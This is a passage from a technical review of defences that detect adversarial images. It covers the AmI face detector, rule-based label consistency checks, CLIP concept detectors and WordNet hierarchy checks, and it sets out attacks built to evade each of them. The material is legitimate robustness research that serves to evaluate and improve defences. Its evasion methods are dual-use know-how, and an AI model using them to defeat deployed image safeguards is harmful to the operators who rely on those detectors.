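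*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) makes the same calculation for defences that use fresh random numbers for each prediction. An attacker can keep submitting one image until such a defence fails. AmI always gives the same answer for the same image, so the attacker has to make a new image for each try.

An attacker with copies of both networks can retry offline and submit only an image that passes to the deployed system. Without those copies, the attacker has to retry on the live system and gets about two dozen rejections before an image passes, so an operator who locks accounts after five rejections would stop most such attacks.

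In slides for a talk, Carlini (2021) repeats a comparison by David Evans, one of the designers of feature squeezing. Cryptographers aim to limit an attack's probability of success to 2⁻¹²⁸ and systems security researchers to 2⁻³², while in machine learning the figure is about one half. At 2⁻³², an attacker would need roughly three billion independent tries for an even chance of success. Against a detector with a 97% detection rate, the attacker would have the same chance after 25 tries.

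### A different setting for the second network

Two later papers defend AmI in part. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023) reported that AmI could still detect Carlini's attack with other hyperparameters, but Ma withdrew the paper nine days after posting it. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) repeats the claim and describes the experiments in detail.

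They first failed to reproduce the original results. With the published code and data, and β set to 60, AmI caught 19% and 40% of the patch attacks instead of 97% and 98%, and 66% of the FGSM attacks instead of 91%. They could match the published figures only by choosing a different β for each kind of attack, from 8 for patches to 19 for one of the glasses attacks. They conclude that Tao and colleagues had tuned β. Tao and colleagues may have done so, but the match is weak evidence because it is easy to adjust one setting until one number matches. Either way, someone deploying the detector couldn't choose β to suit an attack they hadn't seen yet.

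Ma and Ye then used Carlini's code to make 6,705 attack images and counted how the two networks answered.

| Original network | Second network | AmI's decision | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | accept | 4,241 | 437 |
| correct | wrong | reject | 10 | 4,948 |
| wrong | correct | reject | 4 | 0 |
| wrong | same wrong name | accept | 3 | 0 |
| wrong | different wrong name | reject | 6 | 1,320 |
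| **Total** | | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

Three images got past AmI at a β of 60 and none at a β of 5. Ma and Ye present the result at 5 as a detection rate of 100% under Carlini's conditions. But at that setting AmI also rejected 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 failed attack images, which the original network still identified correctly. The second network named the right person in only 437 of 6,705 cases, and a network that gives nearly random names will disagree with the original on almost any attack image. The 92% is not strictly a false positive rate, because it comes from failed attacks, but AmI would probably reject ordinary photographs nearly as often.

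The experiment is also a poor replication of Carlini's. At a β of 60, only 13 of the 4,264 images fooled even the original network, whereas Carlini's method starts from images that fool it with high confidence. At a β of 5, 1,320 of 6,705 images fooled it, although β has no effect on the original network. Ma and Ye say only that 4,264 of the attacks ran successfully at a β of 60, which doesn't explain the difference.

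AmI's decisions also varied with the operating system and the software framework. In one example, the original network misidentified person 1997 as person 32 in all three set-ups that Ma and Ye tried. Under Linux with the Caffe framework, the second network also output 32, so AmI accepted the image. With PyTorch, the second network output 845 under Windows and 722 on a Mac, so AmI rejected the image both times. Ma and Ye suggest that the Caffe and PyTorch versions of VGG-Face differ in accuracy. Each set-up had only three or four successful attacks, too few to measure how much the results vary or to identify which component is responsible.

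The reproductions show that images selected to pass at one setting can fail at another, but not that AmI resists an attacker at the new setting, because Ma and Ye did not redesign the attack for it. An attacker who did so would repeat the search with a β of 5 and keep whatever passed. None of 1,320 images that fooled the original network passed, so the chance per try is probably below about 0.23%. At that rate, half of the searches would take more than 300 tries if the tries were independent. That is an improvement over 25, but the detector rejects nearly everything at this setting.

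An attacker with access to both networks could also use the joint objective, as Carlini and Wagner did against the dropout detector, instead of retrying until an attack succeeds by chance. The two networks share all their weights, which probably helps the attacker. Carlini expected an attack aimed at the defence to be much more efficient than the retries, but neither he nor Ma and Ye ran one.

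## Class labels checked against logical rules

When images of one class can have different labels, listing every allowed combination soon becomes impractical, but a few logical rules, such as "every cat is an animal", can describe them all. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues used such rules to detect adversarial examples in *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?* (2020). The journal version, *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (2022), adds more attacks and a comparison with another defence.

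The classifier gives each label its own sigmoid output between 0 and 1, so one image can be both "cat" and "animal". Because the design doesn't force these outputs to agree, the network can output "cat" without "animal", or no label at all.

### Turning rules into penalties

Melacci and colleagues convert each rule into a penalty, which is 0 when the outputs obey the rule perfectly and rises towards 1 as they break it. For "every cat is an animal", the penalty is

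f_cat × (1 − f_animal)

where f is the network's output for a label. With 0.9 for "cat" and 0.2 for "animal", it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A rule with several conditions multiplies them all, so "anything that flies and lays eggs is a bird" becomes f_fly × f_eggs × (1 − f_bird).

The table applies four rules from the paper to hypothetical outputs for a picture of a motorbike. The class-only attack raises "cat" to 0.9 and lowers "motorbike" to 0.1. As a side effect, "vehicle" falls to 0.8 and "animal" rises to 0.2, but the model still predicts "vehicle" and not "animal". The consistent attack reverses all four predictions.

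| Rule | Penalty | No attack | Class-only attack | Consistent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are animals | f_cat (1 − f_animal) | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Motorbikes are vehicles | f_motorbike (1 − f_vehicle) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Vehicles are not animals | f_vehicle · f_animal | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| At least one label applies | product of all four (1 − f) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| **Sum** | | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

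The detector adds up the penalties φₕ, each with a weight μₕ for the rule's importance, and rejects the image if the sum exceeds a threshold τ:

φ(x) = Σₕ μₕ φₕ(x) > τ

Melacci and colleagues chose τ on a validation set so that the check would reject no more than about 10% of ordinary images.

The same penalties can shape the network during training, which then minimises

supervised loss + λ · (average of φ over the training images)

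The second term needs no labels, so the network can also learn from unlabelled images. In all three of the paper's datasets, only 30% of the training images had labels. On ANIMALS, each of those images kept a tenth of its labels, so the network was trained with about 3% of the full set of labels.

| Dataset | Main classes | Auxiliary labels | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | 7 species | 26 properties | Anything with feathers is a bird |
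| CIFAR-100 | 100 classes | 20 groups | Every trout is a fish |
| PASCAL-Part | 20 kinds of object | 44 parts | Handlebars belong to a bicycle or a motorbike |

Training with the rules slightly improved performance on ordinary images. In the networks whose last convolutional layer was also retrained, main-class accuracy rose from 98.5% to 99.1% on ANIMALS and from 60.5% to 61.6% on CIFAR-100. PASCAL-Part images can show several objects, so Melacci and colleagues instead used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The F1 score rose from 70.4% to 75.0%.

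### Rules that hold too easily

An if-then rule holds automatically when its "if" part is false. If the network doesn't output "cat", a rule that begins "if cat" is satisfied whatever the other outputs are. Melacci and colleagues warn that an attacker could avoid rejection by pushing the conditions of the rules towards zero.

The ANIMALS rules are very vulnerable to this. Sixteen of the 18 go from properties to a conclusion. For example, a tawny carnivore with dark spots is a cheetah, and a bird that flies well is an albatross. None goes from a species to its properties, so no rule requires an ostrich to be a bird. Predicting only "ostrich" and "mammal" therefore breaks none of the 18 rules.

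A consistent attack on ANIMALS therefore needs few changes. To pass off an albatross as an ostrich, an attacker can change the species, switch off "good flier" and leave the other 25 properties as they were. Each species is the conclusion of only one rule, so switching off one condition of that rule lets the attacker choose any other species.

Melacci and colleagues advise giving more weight to rules that require some label to be present. On ANIMALS, they gave a weight of 10 to the rule that exactly one species applies. That stops an attacker from erasing the species, but it doesn't require the predicted properties to match the new species.

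### Outputs that agree everywhere

The check also depends on the network breaking the rules when it sees something unusual. Training encourages it to obey them on the training images, with no guarantee elsewhere, and an adversarial example should fall in the region where obedience breaks down. If the network obeys the rules there too, the check has nothing to detect. Melacci and colleagues call this "pairing". They define outputs as strongly paired when

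|φ(H) − φ(L)| ≈ 0

where φ(L) is the average penalty on the training images and φ(H) is the average on points scattered around the region where those images lie.

Training a network on the same rules used for detection can weaken the detector, because training makes the labels change together, while the detector relies on attacks making them inconsistent. Melacci and colleagues note that penalising rule violations leaves more room for disagreement than a design that forces the outputs to obey the rules. Even so, in the CIFAR-100 attacks they inspected, the network often also gave a strong output for the wrong class's group, as the rules require. On PASCAL-Part, the check worked better in networks trained without the rules, although Melacci and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognising small parts.

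All the outputs also come from one layer on a shared backbone, which may make it easier for one perturbation to change related labels together.

### Hiding the auxiliary labels

Many systems need to show users only one class. Melacci and colleagues point out that such a system can still predict auxiliary labels internally and check them against the class. A user of the ANIMALS classifier would see a species or a rejection, but not the outputs for "feathers" or "hoofs".

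This makes the detector harder to attack from outside. Someone who can only submit images learns whether the system rejected an image, but not which rule it broke or how far the penalty is above the threshold. Carlini's attack on the face detector AmI needed only the accept-or-reject result from the check, although it also used the original network's gradients. Anyone with a copy of the network can read the hidden outputs directly.

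The check takes almost no extra work for a classifier that already predicts all the labels. A single-label classifier first has to learn the auxiliary labels, so at least part of the training data needs those labels.

### Results against unaware attacks

Melacci and colleagues tested two kinds of unaware attacker. One trains a substitute network with the same architecture on different data, then transfers its adversarial examples to the real network. The other has the real network's gradients but attacks only the main classes. They plotted results for L2 budgets of up to 1 on ANIMALS, 0.2 on CIFAR-100 and 2 on PASCAL-Part. For transferred attacks, the check improved the results at almost every budget on all three datasets. Networks trained with a heavier rule penalty performed slightly worse at first but declined less as the budget grew.

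The detailed comparisons use budgets of 0.5 for ANIMALS and 0.03 for CIFAR-100. Spread evenly over an image, the CIFAR-100 budget changes each value by only about a seventh of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change more than 50 times as large.

The scoring also favours the detector, because rejecting an altered image counts as a success even if the attack failed, while rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error. On CIFAR-100, the rule-trained network's accuracy was 61.0% on transferred examples from an attack called Square, about the same as its 60.0% without an attack. With the check switched on, the score was 56.7% for unaltered images and 67.1% for the Square examples. This gap of about 10 points roughly matches the share of ordinary images that the threshold was meant to reject.

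The share of wrong answers that the check rejects is more informative. It can be calculated from the scores with and without the check, assuming that both used the same altered images. The table gives this share for the retrained network that also learned the rules, under three attacks. APGD-CE uses Auto-PGD to make the correct class less likely, and APGD-T targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third is the paper's own multi-label attack, run without knowledge of the rules.

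| Unaware attack | ANIMALS: score without and with check | Wrong answers rejected | CIFAR-100: score without and with check | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-label attack, transferred | 76.7%, 98.3% | 93% | 51.6%, 60.2% | 18% |
| APGD-CE, transferred | 57.5%, 82.2% | 58% | 52.2%, 59.5% | 15% |
| APGD-T, with gradients | 18.0%, 97.3% | 97% | 28.3%, 41.1% | 18% |
| APGD-CE, with gradients | 51.1%, 66.6% | 32% | 29.6%, 37.8% | 12% |

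On ANIMALS, the check rejected 97% of the wrong answers under one attack but 32% under APGD-CE, although both attacks had the same access and neither took account of the rules. Melacci and colleagues explain that APGD-CE produces confident mistakes in regions where the outputs are paired. An attacker who pushes the wrong class hard enough can therefore get past the rules without knowing them, because the auxiliary labels change to match.

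On CIFAR-100, the check did little better than rejecting images at random. Rejecting a random tenth of the images would catch about 10% of the wrong answers, and the check caught 12% to 18%. Its rules mostly assign classes to groups, so it cannot detect an attack that changes the predicted label from trout to shark, which are both in the fish group.

### Comparison with neural rejection

Melacci and colleagues compared the rule check with neural rejection. This defence replaces the network's last layer with a classifier whose scores fall as an image's features move away from those of the training images, and it rejects an image if the highest score is too low. Neither defence needs examples of attacks.

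Neither defence was consistently better. On ANIMALS, the retrained network with rules and the check scored 66.6% under APGD-CE with gradients, and neural rejection scored 38.3%. When only the last layer was retrained, neural rejection scored higher, at 58.5% against 47.8%.

The two defences had very different false positive rates, which makes even this comparison hard to interpret. On unaltered ANIMALS images, the rule check lowered accuracy from about 99% to between 91.8% and 93.2%, so it rejected roughly 6% to 8% of them. Neural rejection kept accuracy at 98.6% or more, so it rejected at most 1.4%. With a threshold strict enough to reject as many unaltered images as the rule check did, neural rejection would probably have caught more attacks.

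### An attack that knows the rules

The aware attack, which Melacci and colleagues call MKA, adds the rule penalty to an ordinary attack. Within the perturbation budget, it minimises

max(l_p(x′), −κ) − min(l_n(x′), κ) + α · φ(x′)

Here l_p is the lowest logit among the correct labels, and l_n is the highest logit among the wrong ones. The attack lowers l_p and raises l_n. Once either has moved past the margin κ, the attack can move on to the next label. The last term, weighted by α, pulls the outputs back towards combinations that obey the rules. Setting α to 0 gives the unaware version in the previous table.

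Unlike the joint objective, this formula doesn't require the attacker to pick a target for every label. The penalty is also smooth, so the attacker can use its gradient to fix rule violations, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no table. The predicted labels only need to satisfy the rules well enough to bring the sum below τ.

The paper shows both versions of the attack on one picture of an albatross, with a budget of 1. The unaware attack changed the predicted label to "ostrich", but the penalty rose above the threshold and the check rejected the image. The aware attack produced the same label and at first raised the penalty, but then brought it back below the threshold, so the image passed. Neither perturbation was noticeable, whereas the consistent attacks on reasoning labels were much easier for people to see.

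At the fixed budgets, the aware attack reduced the rule-trained network's score to 60.7% on ANIMALS and 37.6% on CIFAR-100. By the same calculation as before, the check rejected 42% of the wrong answers on ANIMALS and 9% on CIFAR-100, which is no better than chance.

Melacci and colleagues say that getting past the check takes a larger perturbation, but they don't say how much larger. Their curves show that on ANIMALS, attackers needed a larger perturbation budget to do the same damage to a network trained with the rules as to one trained without them. On CIFAR-100, this held only for small budgets. With a large enough budget, attackers who knew about the check always succeeded.

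The 60.7% on ANIMALS probably overstates the detector's strength, because MKA, the attack that uses the rules, was not very good. It did less damage than APGD-CE, which doesn't use them, against four of the five networks with the check.

| ANIMALS network, with the check | Score under APGD-CE | Score under MKA with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer retrained, no rules in training | 43.3% | 49.8% |
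| Last layer retrained, light rule penalty | 47.8% | 56.8% |
| Last layer retrained, heavy rule penalty | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| More layers retrained, no rules in training | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| More layers retrained, light rule penalty | 66.6% | 60.7% |

An attacker who knows more should do at least as well as one who knows less. Melacci and colleagues point out that APGD-CE restarts several times and adapts its step size, while MKA takes 50 plain steps. Adding the rule penalty to APGD-CE would combine the advantages of both attacks. Counting an image as safe only if it survives every attack would also combine them, and could lower the scores but not raise them. The rules also suggest that a stronger attack is possible, because switching off a single property is often enough to satisfy them, yet the check still caught 42% of the wrong answers.

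### Would an attacker know the rules?

Melacci and colleagues base much of their case on the attacker not knowing the rules. They argue that attackers are unlikely to have access to the rules in many practical settings, and that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to infer them.

The rules in the paper's experiments were public. The ANIMALS rules come from a benchmark in a 1986 book on the programming language Lisp, and the groups in CIFAR-100 are part of the public dataset. The paper presents it as an advantage that experts can write such rules down easily, but an attacker can also guess them. A private system might use less obvious rules, such as which faults occur together in a factory.

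An attacker can satisfy the rules without knowing them. About nine in ten ordinary photographs of ostriches pass the check. Someone with a copy of the network can run one of these photographs through it, record all 33 outputs, and use them as targets for the joint objective. Matching the photograph's internal features, as Tramèr and colleagues did to attack other detectors, would also work. Keeping the weights and hidden outputs secret therefore protects the detector more than keeping the rules secret.

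The detector tolerates imperfect rules. Melacci and colleagues removed all the ANIMALS rules that mention mammals or birds, and the rest still helped against unaware attacks, though less than the full set. They also tried wrong rules, such as "anything that flies is a mammal". The check still helped because the correct rules outweighed the wrong ones in the sum. Loosening four conclusions, for example from "zebra" to "zebra or tiger", did the most harm. Under the aware attack, neither the number of rules nor their accuracy made a clear difference.

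### Parts annotated in each image

Unlike the reasoning labels from ConceptNet, the labels in PASCAL-Part give the network information about the image beyond its class. People marked the parts visible in each picture, so two cars can have different labels. In ANIMALS, properties such as giving milk or laying eggs are rarely visible and evidently follow from the species.

The rules have to allow for parts that are out of view. The rule for cars requires at least one of 11 parts, such as a wheel, a door or a number plate. 2,047 combinations of those parts satisfy it, whereas fixed labels would allow only one. Other rules go from parts to objects, so a wheel implies an aeroplane, a car, a bicycle, a bus or a motorbike.

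These tolerant rules leave many pairs of classes unprotected. Every part listed for a cat can also belong to a dog, so an attacker can change "cat" to "dog" without changing any part labels. The same is true of cars and buses, and of cows and sheep. Boats, tables, chairs and sofas have no listed parts, so an attacker can add any of these labels to an image without breaking a rule. Stricter rules would separate more classes, but they would also reject more ordinary photographs in which something hides a part.

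Small parts are also hard to recognise. Without rule training, the retrained network's average penalty on ordinary test images was 2.45 on PASCAL-Part and 0.38 on ANIMALS. These numbers are not directly comparable because the datasets have different rules, but a high penalty on ordinary images forces the designer to set a high threshold. Melacci and colleagues report that the check improved results on PASCAL-Part under unaware attacks but helped much less under the aware attack. They give these results only as curves.

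Part labels can also support a stricter score that counts missing parts against a class, so an attacker can't pass just by erasing parts. To compute such a score, *UnMask* (Freitas and Chen, 2020) extracts parts such as a beak, wings and eyes in a separate step and compares them with the parts expected for the predicted class. A review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), gives the example of a bicycle image altered so that the classifier labels it a bird. The extracted parts overlap little with a bird's, so the detector rejects the image and can then suggest the class with the largest overlap. Freitas and Chen report detecting up to 96.75% of attacks, but in a "gray-box" setting, where the attacker knows only part of the system.

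### Attributes from separate models

Labels can be harder to change together when a detector predicts them with different methods. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses the rule that a stop sign is an octagon. It proposes checking the sign classifier against a separate shape detector, which could use traditional computer vision instead of a neural network. There is then no reason to expect a perturbation designed for the classifier to also make the shape detector find an octagon.

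Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, measured how much protection separately predicted attributes give. Their system infers the class from attributes such as a traffic sign's colour, shape and symbol. It corrects errors instead of rejecting images. If any two classes differ in at least d attributes, it treats combinations within

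r = ⌊(d − 1) / 2⌋

changes of a class as belonging to that class, where the brackets mean rounding down. With d = 5, it can absorb two wrong attributes. A detector that accepted only exact combinations would notice up to four.

The system worked well as long as the attack stayed within that limit. One test used images of five handwritten digits side by side, with each digit as an attribute (d = 5). When an attack targeted one digit with an L∞ budget of ε = 0.11, accuracy stayed above 80%, compared with less than 40% for the version without the correction. When the attack targeted two digits, the system beat the best alternative by 37 percentage points, but this lead shrank with three or more. Attacking more digits did not require a larger ε.

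On traffic signs, an attack on one attribute also damaged the predictions of the others. Chen and Zhao attribute this to attributes that always occur together in the training images. Every diamond-shaped sign in their dataset is white, so the network may use the shape to recognise the colour. An attack aimed only at the shape can then change the predicted colour too. Training on adversarial examples aimed at one randomly chosen attribute at a time reduced the effect considerably. Separate output layers were not enough by themselves; the network had to learn to recognise each attribute from its own evidence.

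When a classifier infers the class from the attributes, the two can hardly disagree, which is a drawback for detection. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studied such classifiers, called concept bottleneck models, on 15 bird species. An attacker who changed the concept scores directly could change the predicted species with an average shift of only 0.46. A new training method reportedly raised the required shift to more than 4,200. That figure can't describe a possible attack, because two sets of 312 scores between 0 and 1 can be at most 17.7 apart.

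In some bottleneck models, the predicted class and concepts can disagree even without an attack. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) shows a model that correctly identified a green violetear, a species of hummingbird, but got some of its concepts wrong. A consistency check would have rejected this correct answer. The concept scores seem to carry information about the species beyond what the concept names describe.

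### Detectors that use concepts from language

Several detectors since 2025 look for disturbances in concept scores without checking them against explicit rules, and most of the evidence for them comes from standard attacks. *Concept-SAE* (2025) found that a vision model's concept scores were less certain on adversarial examples, but compared detectors only on FGSM attacks. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) reports detecting 100% of FGSM and PGD attacks on photographs of faces, with a 1% false positive rate. An older detector in the same comparison also caught 100%, with a 2% false positive rate, so the test was too easy to separate the two detectors.

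Vision-language models such as CLIP can score an image against any phrase, so they don't need a separately trained output for every label. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses ten phrases such as "An image with corrupted pixels". These describe tampering instead of the image's content, so the detector looks for traces of an attack and doesn't test whether labels agree. The Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks, which search for very small perturbations, were the hardest to detect. All the attacks targeted separate classifiers, not CLIP.

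*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports the most informative recent test, because it includes attacks that take the detector into account. The detector scores each image against 70 general phrases in seven categories, including animals, vehicles, food and plants, and computes 43 features from the scores, such as the average for each category and how far related phrases disagree. A small network, trained on ordinary and adversarial images, then decides whether to reject the image. It learns which patterns are suspicious instead of applying rules like "every cat is an animal".

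On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 92.85% of PGD adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 5%. The category scores alone caught 74.1%. Measuring how the scores change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast gave the largest single improvement, raising the detection rate to 88.25%. Feature squeezing uses a similar idea, so agreement between concepts explains only part of the result.

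Aware attacks weakened the detector. Against unaware attacks, its AUC was between 91% and nearly 100% when it had trained on the same kind of attack, and at least 90% when it had trained only on PGD and faced other attacks. Under aware attacks, the average fell to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, which means the detector ranked an adversarial image as more suspicious than an ordinary one about four times in five. Four detectors based on distances in CLIP's internal features did worse, averaging 65% to 75%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give few details of the aware attack, and readers can't tell from an AUC of 79.3% how many attacks the detector would catch at a false positive rate of 5%. Processing an image takes about 29 milliseconds, compared with 6 for a simple check of CLIP's confidence, mostly because the model has to run on four versions of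 the image.

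## Object labels checked against a label hierarchy

A detector can also take its rules from an existing dictionary that records, for example, that a bicycle is a wheeled vehicle. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022), in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, propose such a check and an attack designed to pass it. Like the classifiers of Melacci and colleagues, their networks have a separate output for each label, so an attacker can remove "person" or "stop sign" from a picture's labels without replacing it with another label.

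### A hierarchy from WordNet

WordNet is a database of English words that links each meaning to more general and more specific ones. Mahmood and Elhamifar start with the 20 object labels of Pascal-VOC, a standard collection of photographs, and add 15 more general labels from WordNet. For NUS-WIDE, a larger collection of web images, they add 36 general labels to the original 80. The network predicts both the original and the added labels. If a label has several parents in WordNet, they keep only the one closest in meaning, so the labels form a tree.

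The whole Pascal-VOC tree appears in a later paper by Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*. "Bicycle" is at the end of this branch:

instrumentality → conveyance → vehicle → wheeled vehicle → bicycle

The only other child of "wheeled vehicle" is "motor vehicle", which covers cars and motorbikes. Buses and trains belong to "public transport", a separate child of "conveyance".

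Predictions are consistent if they meet two conditions:

1. If a parent label is present, at least one of its children is present.
2. If all the children of a label are absent, the label itself is absent.

The two conditions are logically equivalent. They forbid a parent label without a child label, but allow a child without its parent. *Reliable Hierarchical Operating System Fingerprinting via Conformal Prediction* (2026), which identifies computers' operating systems by family and version, treats both cases as faults, calling the first a sterile violation and the second an orphan violation. Mahmood and Elhamifar mention a bicycle without a wheeled vehicle as a possible sign of attack, but their conditions allow it.

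The conditions therefore fail to detect several attacks. An attacker can add "cat" to any picture without adding "carnivore", or replace "cat" with "dog", which has the same parent. An attacker can also erase every label, because the rule never requires any label to be present.

The rule can also reject correct answers when the list of labels is incomplete. For example, a network that correctly labels a tractor as "motor vehicle" but neither "car" nor "motorbike" violates the rule.

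Mahmood and Elhamifar apply the conditions either locally, to the part of the tree around the label under attack, or globally, to the whole tree. A real defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose and would have to run the local check around every label, which amounts to the global check. The local rates still help show where an attack violates the conditions.

### Removing a bicycle

Suppose a photograph shows a person on a bicycle and the attacker wants the network to miss the bicycle. If the attack removes the label "bicycle" but leaves its parent label, "wheeled vehicle", and the network predicts no car or motorbike, the parent has no child label and the check rejects the image.

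Mahmood and Elhamifar show how the predictions for such a picture change as the L∞ budget of an ordinary attack on "bicycle" increases. These budgets are far larger than those in their main tests.

| Budget ε | Contradiction among vehicle labels | Contradiction among organism labels | Global check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | yes | no | reject |
| 0.125 to 0.175 | yes | yes | reject |
| 0.175 to just below 0.225 | no | yes | reject |
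| 0.225 | no | no | accept |

With a small budget, the attack removes "bicycle" but leaves "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle". With a larger one, it also disturbs the prediction for the person, which the attacker did not intend to change. At 0.225, the image passes the check because the perturbation happened to change enough related labels, although the attack was not designed to make them agree.

### Four attacks

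All four attacks in the 2022 paper use PGD. They differ in which labels they are meant to change and whether they are also meant to leave the others unchanged.

| Attack | Labels to change | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| MLA-α | target | ignored |
| MLA-β | target | held fixed |
| GMLA-α | target and relatives | ignored |
| GMLA-β | target and relatives | held fixed |

If S is the set of labels to change and L is the loss summed over a set of labels, the versions that hold the others fixed minimise

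−L(x′, S) + L(x′, all labels outside S), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The first term pushes the labels in S away from their current values, and the second penalises changes to the other labels. The α versions drop the second term. GMLA-β is a consistent attack that uses the tree to choose a target value for every label.

To find the relatives, the attacker works outwards from the target. After removing a label, the attacker must also remove any present child that has no other present parent, and any parent that has no other present child. The search stops when no further label needs to change.

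How many labels this adds depends on what else is in the picture. For an attack on "bicycle", the Pascal-VOC tree gives:

| Other object in the picture | Labels to remove along with "bicycle" |
|---|---|
| None | wheeled vehicle, vehicle, conveyance, instrumentality |
| Bottle | wheeled vehicle, vehicle, conveyance |
| Bus | wheeled vehicle, vehicle |
| Boat | wheeled vehicle |
| Car | none |

When a picture contains both a car and a bicycle, an attacker who doesn't know about the hierarchy can remove only the "bicycle" label and still pass the check, because the car keeps the "motor vehicle" label present, and that label justifies "wheeled vehicle".

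### Detection rates

In the main tests, each attack targets one randomly chosen label that is present in the image, with an ε of 0.004. For pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this is about the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. The detection rates include only successful attacks.

Mahmood and Elhamifar compare three networks. ML-GCN explicitly learns which labels tend to occur together. Another network uses an asymmetric loss, which compensates for the fact that most labels are absent from any given picture. The third, binary relevance, simply trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label on shared image features. These are the global detection rates:

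| Network and dataset | MLA-α | MLA-β | GMLA-α | GMLA-β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, Pascal-VOC | 71.9% | 94.9% | 45.0% | 0% |
| ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE | 95.2% | 84.2% | 84.3% | 0% |
| Asymmetric loss, Pascal-VOC | 36.9% | 91.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Asymmetric loss, NUS-WIDE | 58.9% | 88.3% | 36.9% | 0% |
| Binary relevance, Pascal-VOC | 42.6% | 91.9% | 43.9% | 0% |
| Binary relevance, NUS-WIDE | 79.5% | 85.8% | 63.5% | 0% |

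The check caught most of the MLA-β attacks and none of the GMLA-β attacks. On ML-GCN, GMLA-β removed its target from 100% of the Pascal-VOC images and 99.6% of the NUS-WIDE images. On the other two networks, it succeeded on 93.3% to 99.1% of images. The extra labels evidently made the attack only slightly harder, presumably because related labels respond to the same changes in the image.

On Pascal-VOC, holding every other label fixed made the attack easier to detect. When MLA-β removes "bicycle", for example, it preserves "wheeled vehicle", which creates the contradiction that the check detects. The attack usually escapes only when another child of "wheeled vehicle", such as "car", is present. MLA-α doesn't hold the parent labels fixed, and they often disappear along with the target. On ML-GCN, the local check caught 37.3% of the MLA-α attacks, compared with 94.9% of the MLA-β attacks.

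The global check caught another 34.6% of the MLA-α attacks because of side effects elsewhere in the tree. In one example, an attack on "boat" also removed "person" but left "organism" without a child. Such side effects are common even between unrelated properties. Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-concept adversarial attacks*, found that attacking a gender classifier reduced a glasses classifier's accuracy from 98.69% to 88.42%. Their remedy, which resembles MLA-β, adds a loss term that protects chosen classifiers from the attack.

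Side effects can cause contradictions in more places in a larger tree. On NUS-WIDE, with 116 labels instead of 35, the local check caught 44.1% of the MLA-α attacks on ML-GCN and the global check caught 95.2%. MLA-β avoids most side effects, so the larger tree didn't help catch it. Its detection rate was even lower than on Pascal-VOC, perhaps because parents in the NUS-WIDE tree average roughly three children instead of two, which makes it more likely that another child is present.

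Extending the target to its relatives solves only the local problem. On ML-GCN with Pascal-VOC, the local check detected 4.4% of GMLA-α attacks, but the global check detected 45.0%. GMLA-β also prevents the side effects, regardless of the number of labels, because each label has its own term in the loss.

Mahmood and Elhamifar write that ordinary attacks are easier to detect on ML-GCN because it explicitly learns relationships between labels. Their figures support this for MLA-α but not for MLA-β, which was slightly harder to detect on ML-GCN than on the other networks in the NUS-WIDE experiments. ML-GCN also learns these relationships largely from which objects appear in the same photographs. A learned link between boats and people may spread an attack from "boat" to "person", whereas a link from "boat" to "vehicle", the category it belongs to, would help keep the predictions consistent.

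The detection rate can depend heavily on the test conditions, even against an attacker who knows nothing about the hierarchy. In 2024, Mahmood and Elhamifar reported how often each attack succeeded and how often it succeeded with consistent labels. Those figures imply that a global check on ML-GCN with Pascal-VOC would catch about 25% of the attacks that ignore the other labels and 31% of those that hold them fixed, down from 71.9% and 94.9%. The budget was larger, at 0.01, and the results were averaged over all choices of target label, but the paper does not explain the drop.

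### Thousands of labels

GMLA-β has a weakness that appears only with much larger label sets. Removing "bicycle" tends to remove other labels that the network associates with it, so the term that protects those labels counteracts the term that removes "bicycle". On OpenImages, which has 9,600 labels, Mahmood and Elhamifar found that the gradients of the two terms often pointed in almost opposite directions. With so many labels to protect, the protective term can outweigh the other.

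Their 2024 attack removes this conflict. If g is the gradient of the loss on the labels to protect, the attack takes the step v that would best change the target labels and subtracts the part that lies along g:

v − g · (g·v) / ‖g‖²

To a first approximation, what remains has no effect on the total loss for the other labels, so the attack no longer pushes the network to be more confident in them. If the two gradients conflict less strongly, the attack instead scales them to the same length and combines them.

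The next table gives the share of OpenImages pictures on which each attack, with a budget of 0.05, changed all its targets and left the labels consistent.

| Labels under attack | GMLA-α | GMLA-β | 2024 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 90.9% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 46.6% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 87.6% | 19.5% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 80.1% | 13.1% | 80.1% |
| 5 | 82.1% | 8.8% | 82.0% |

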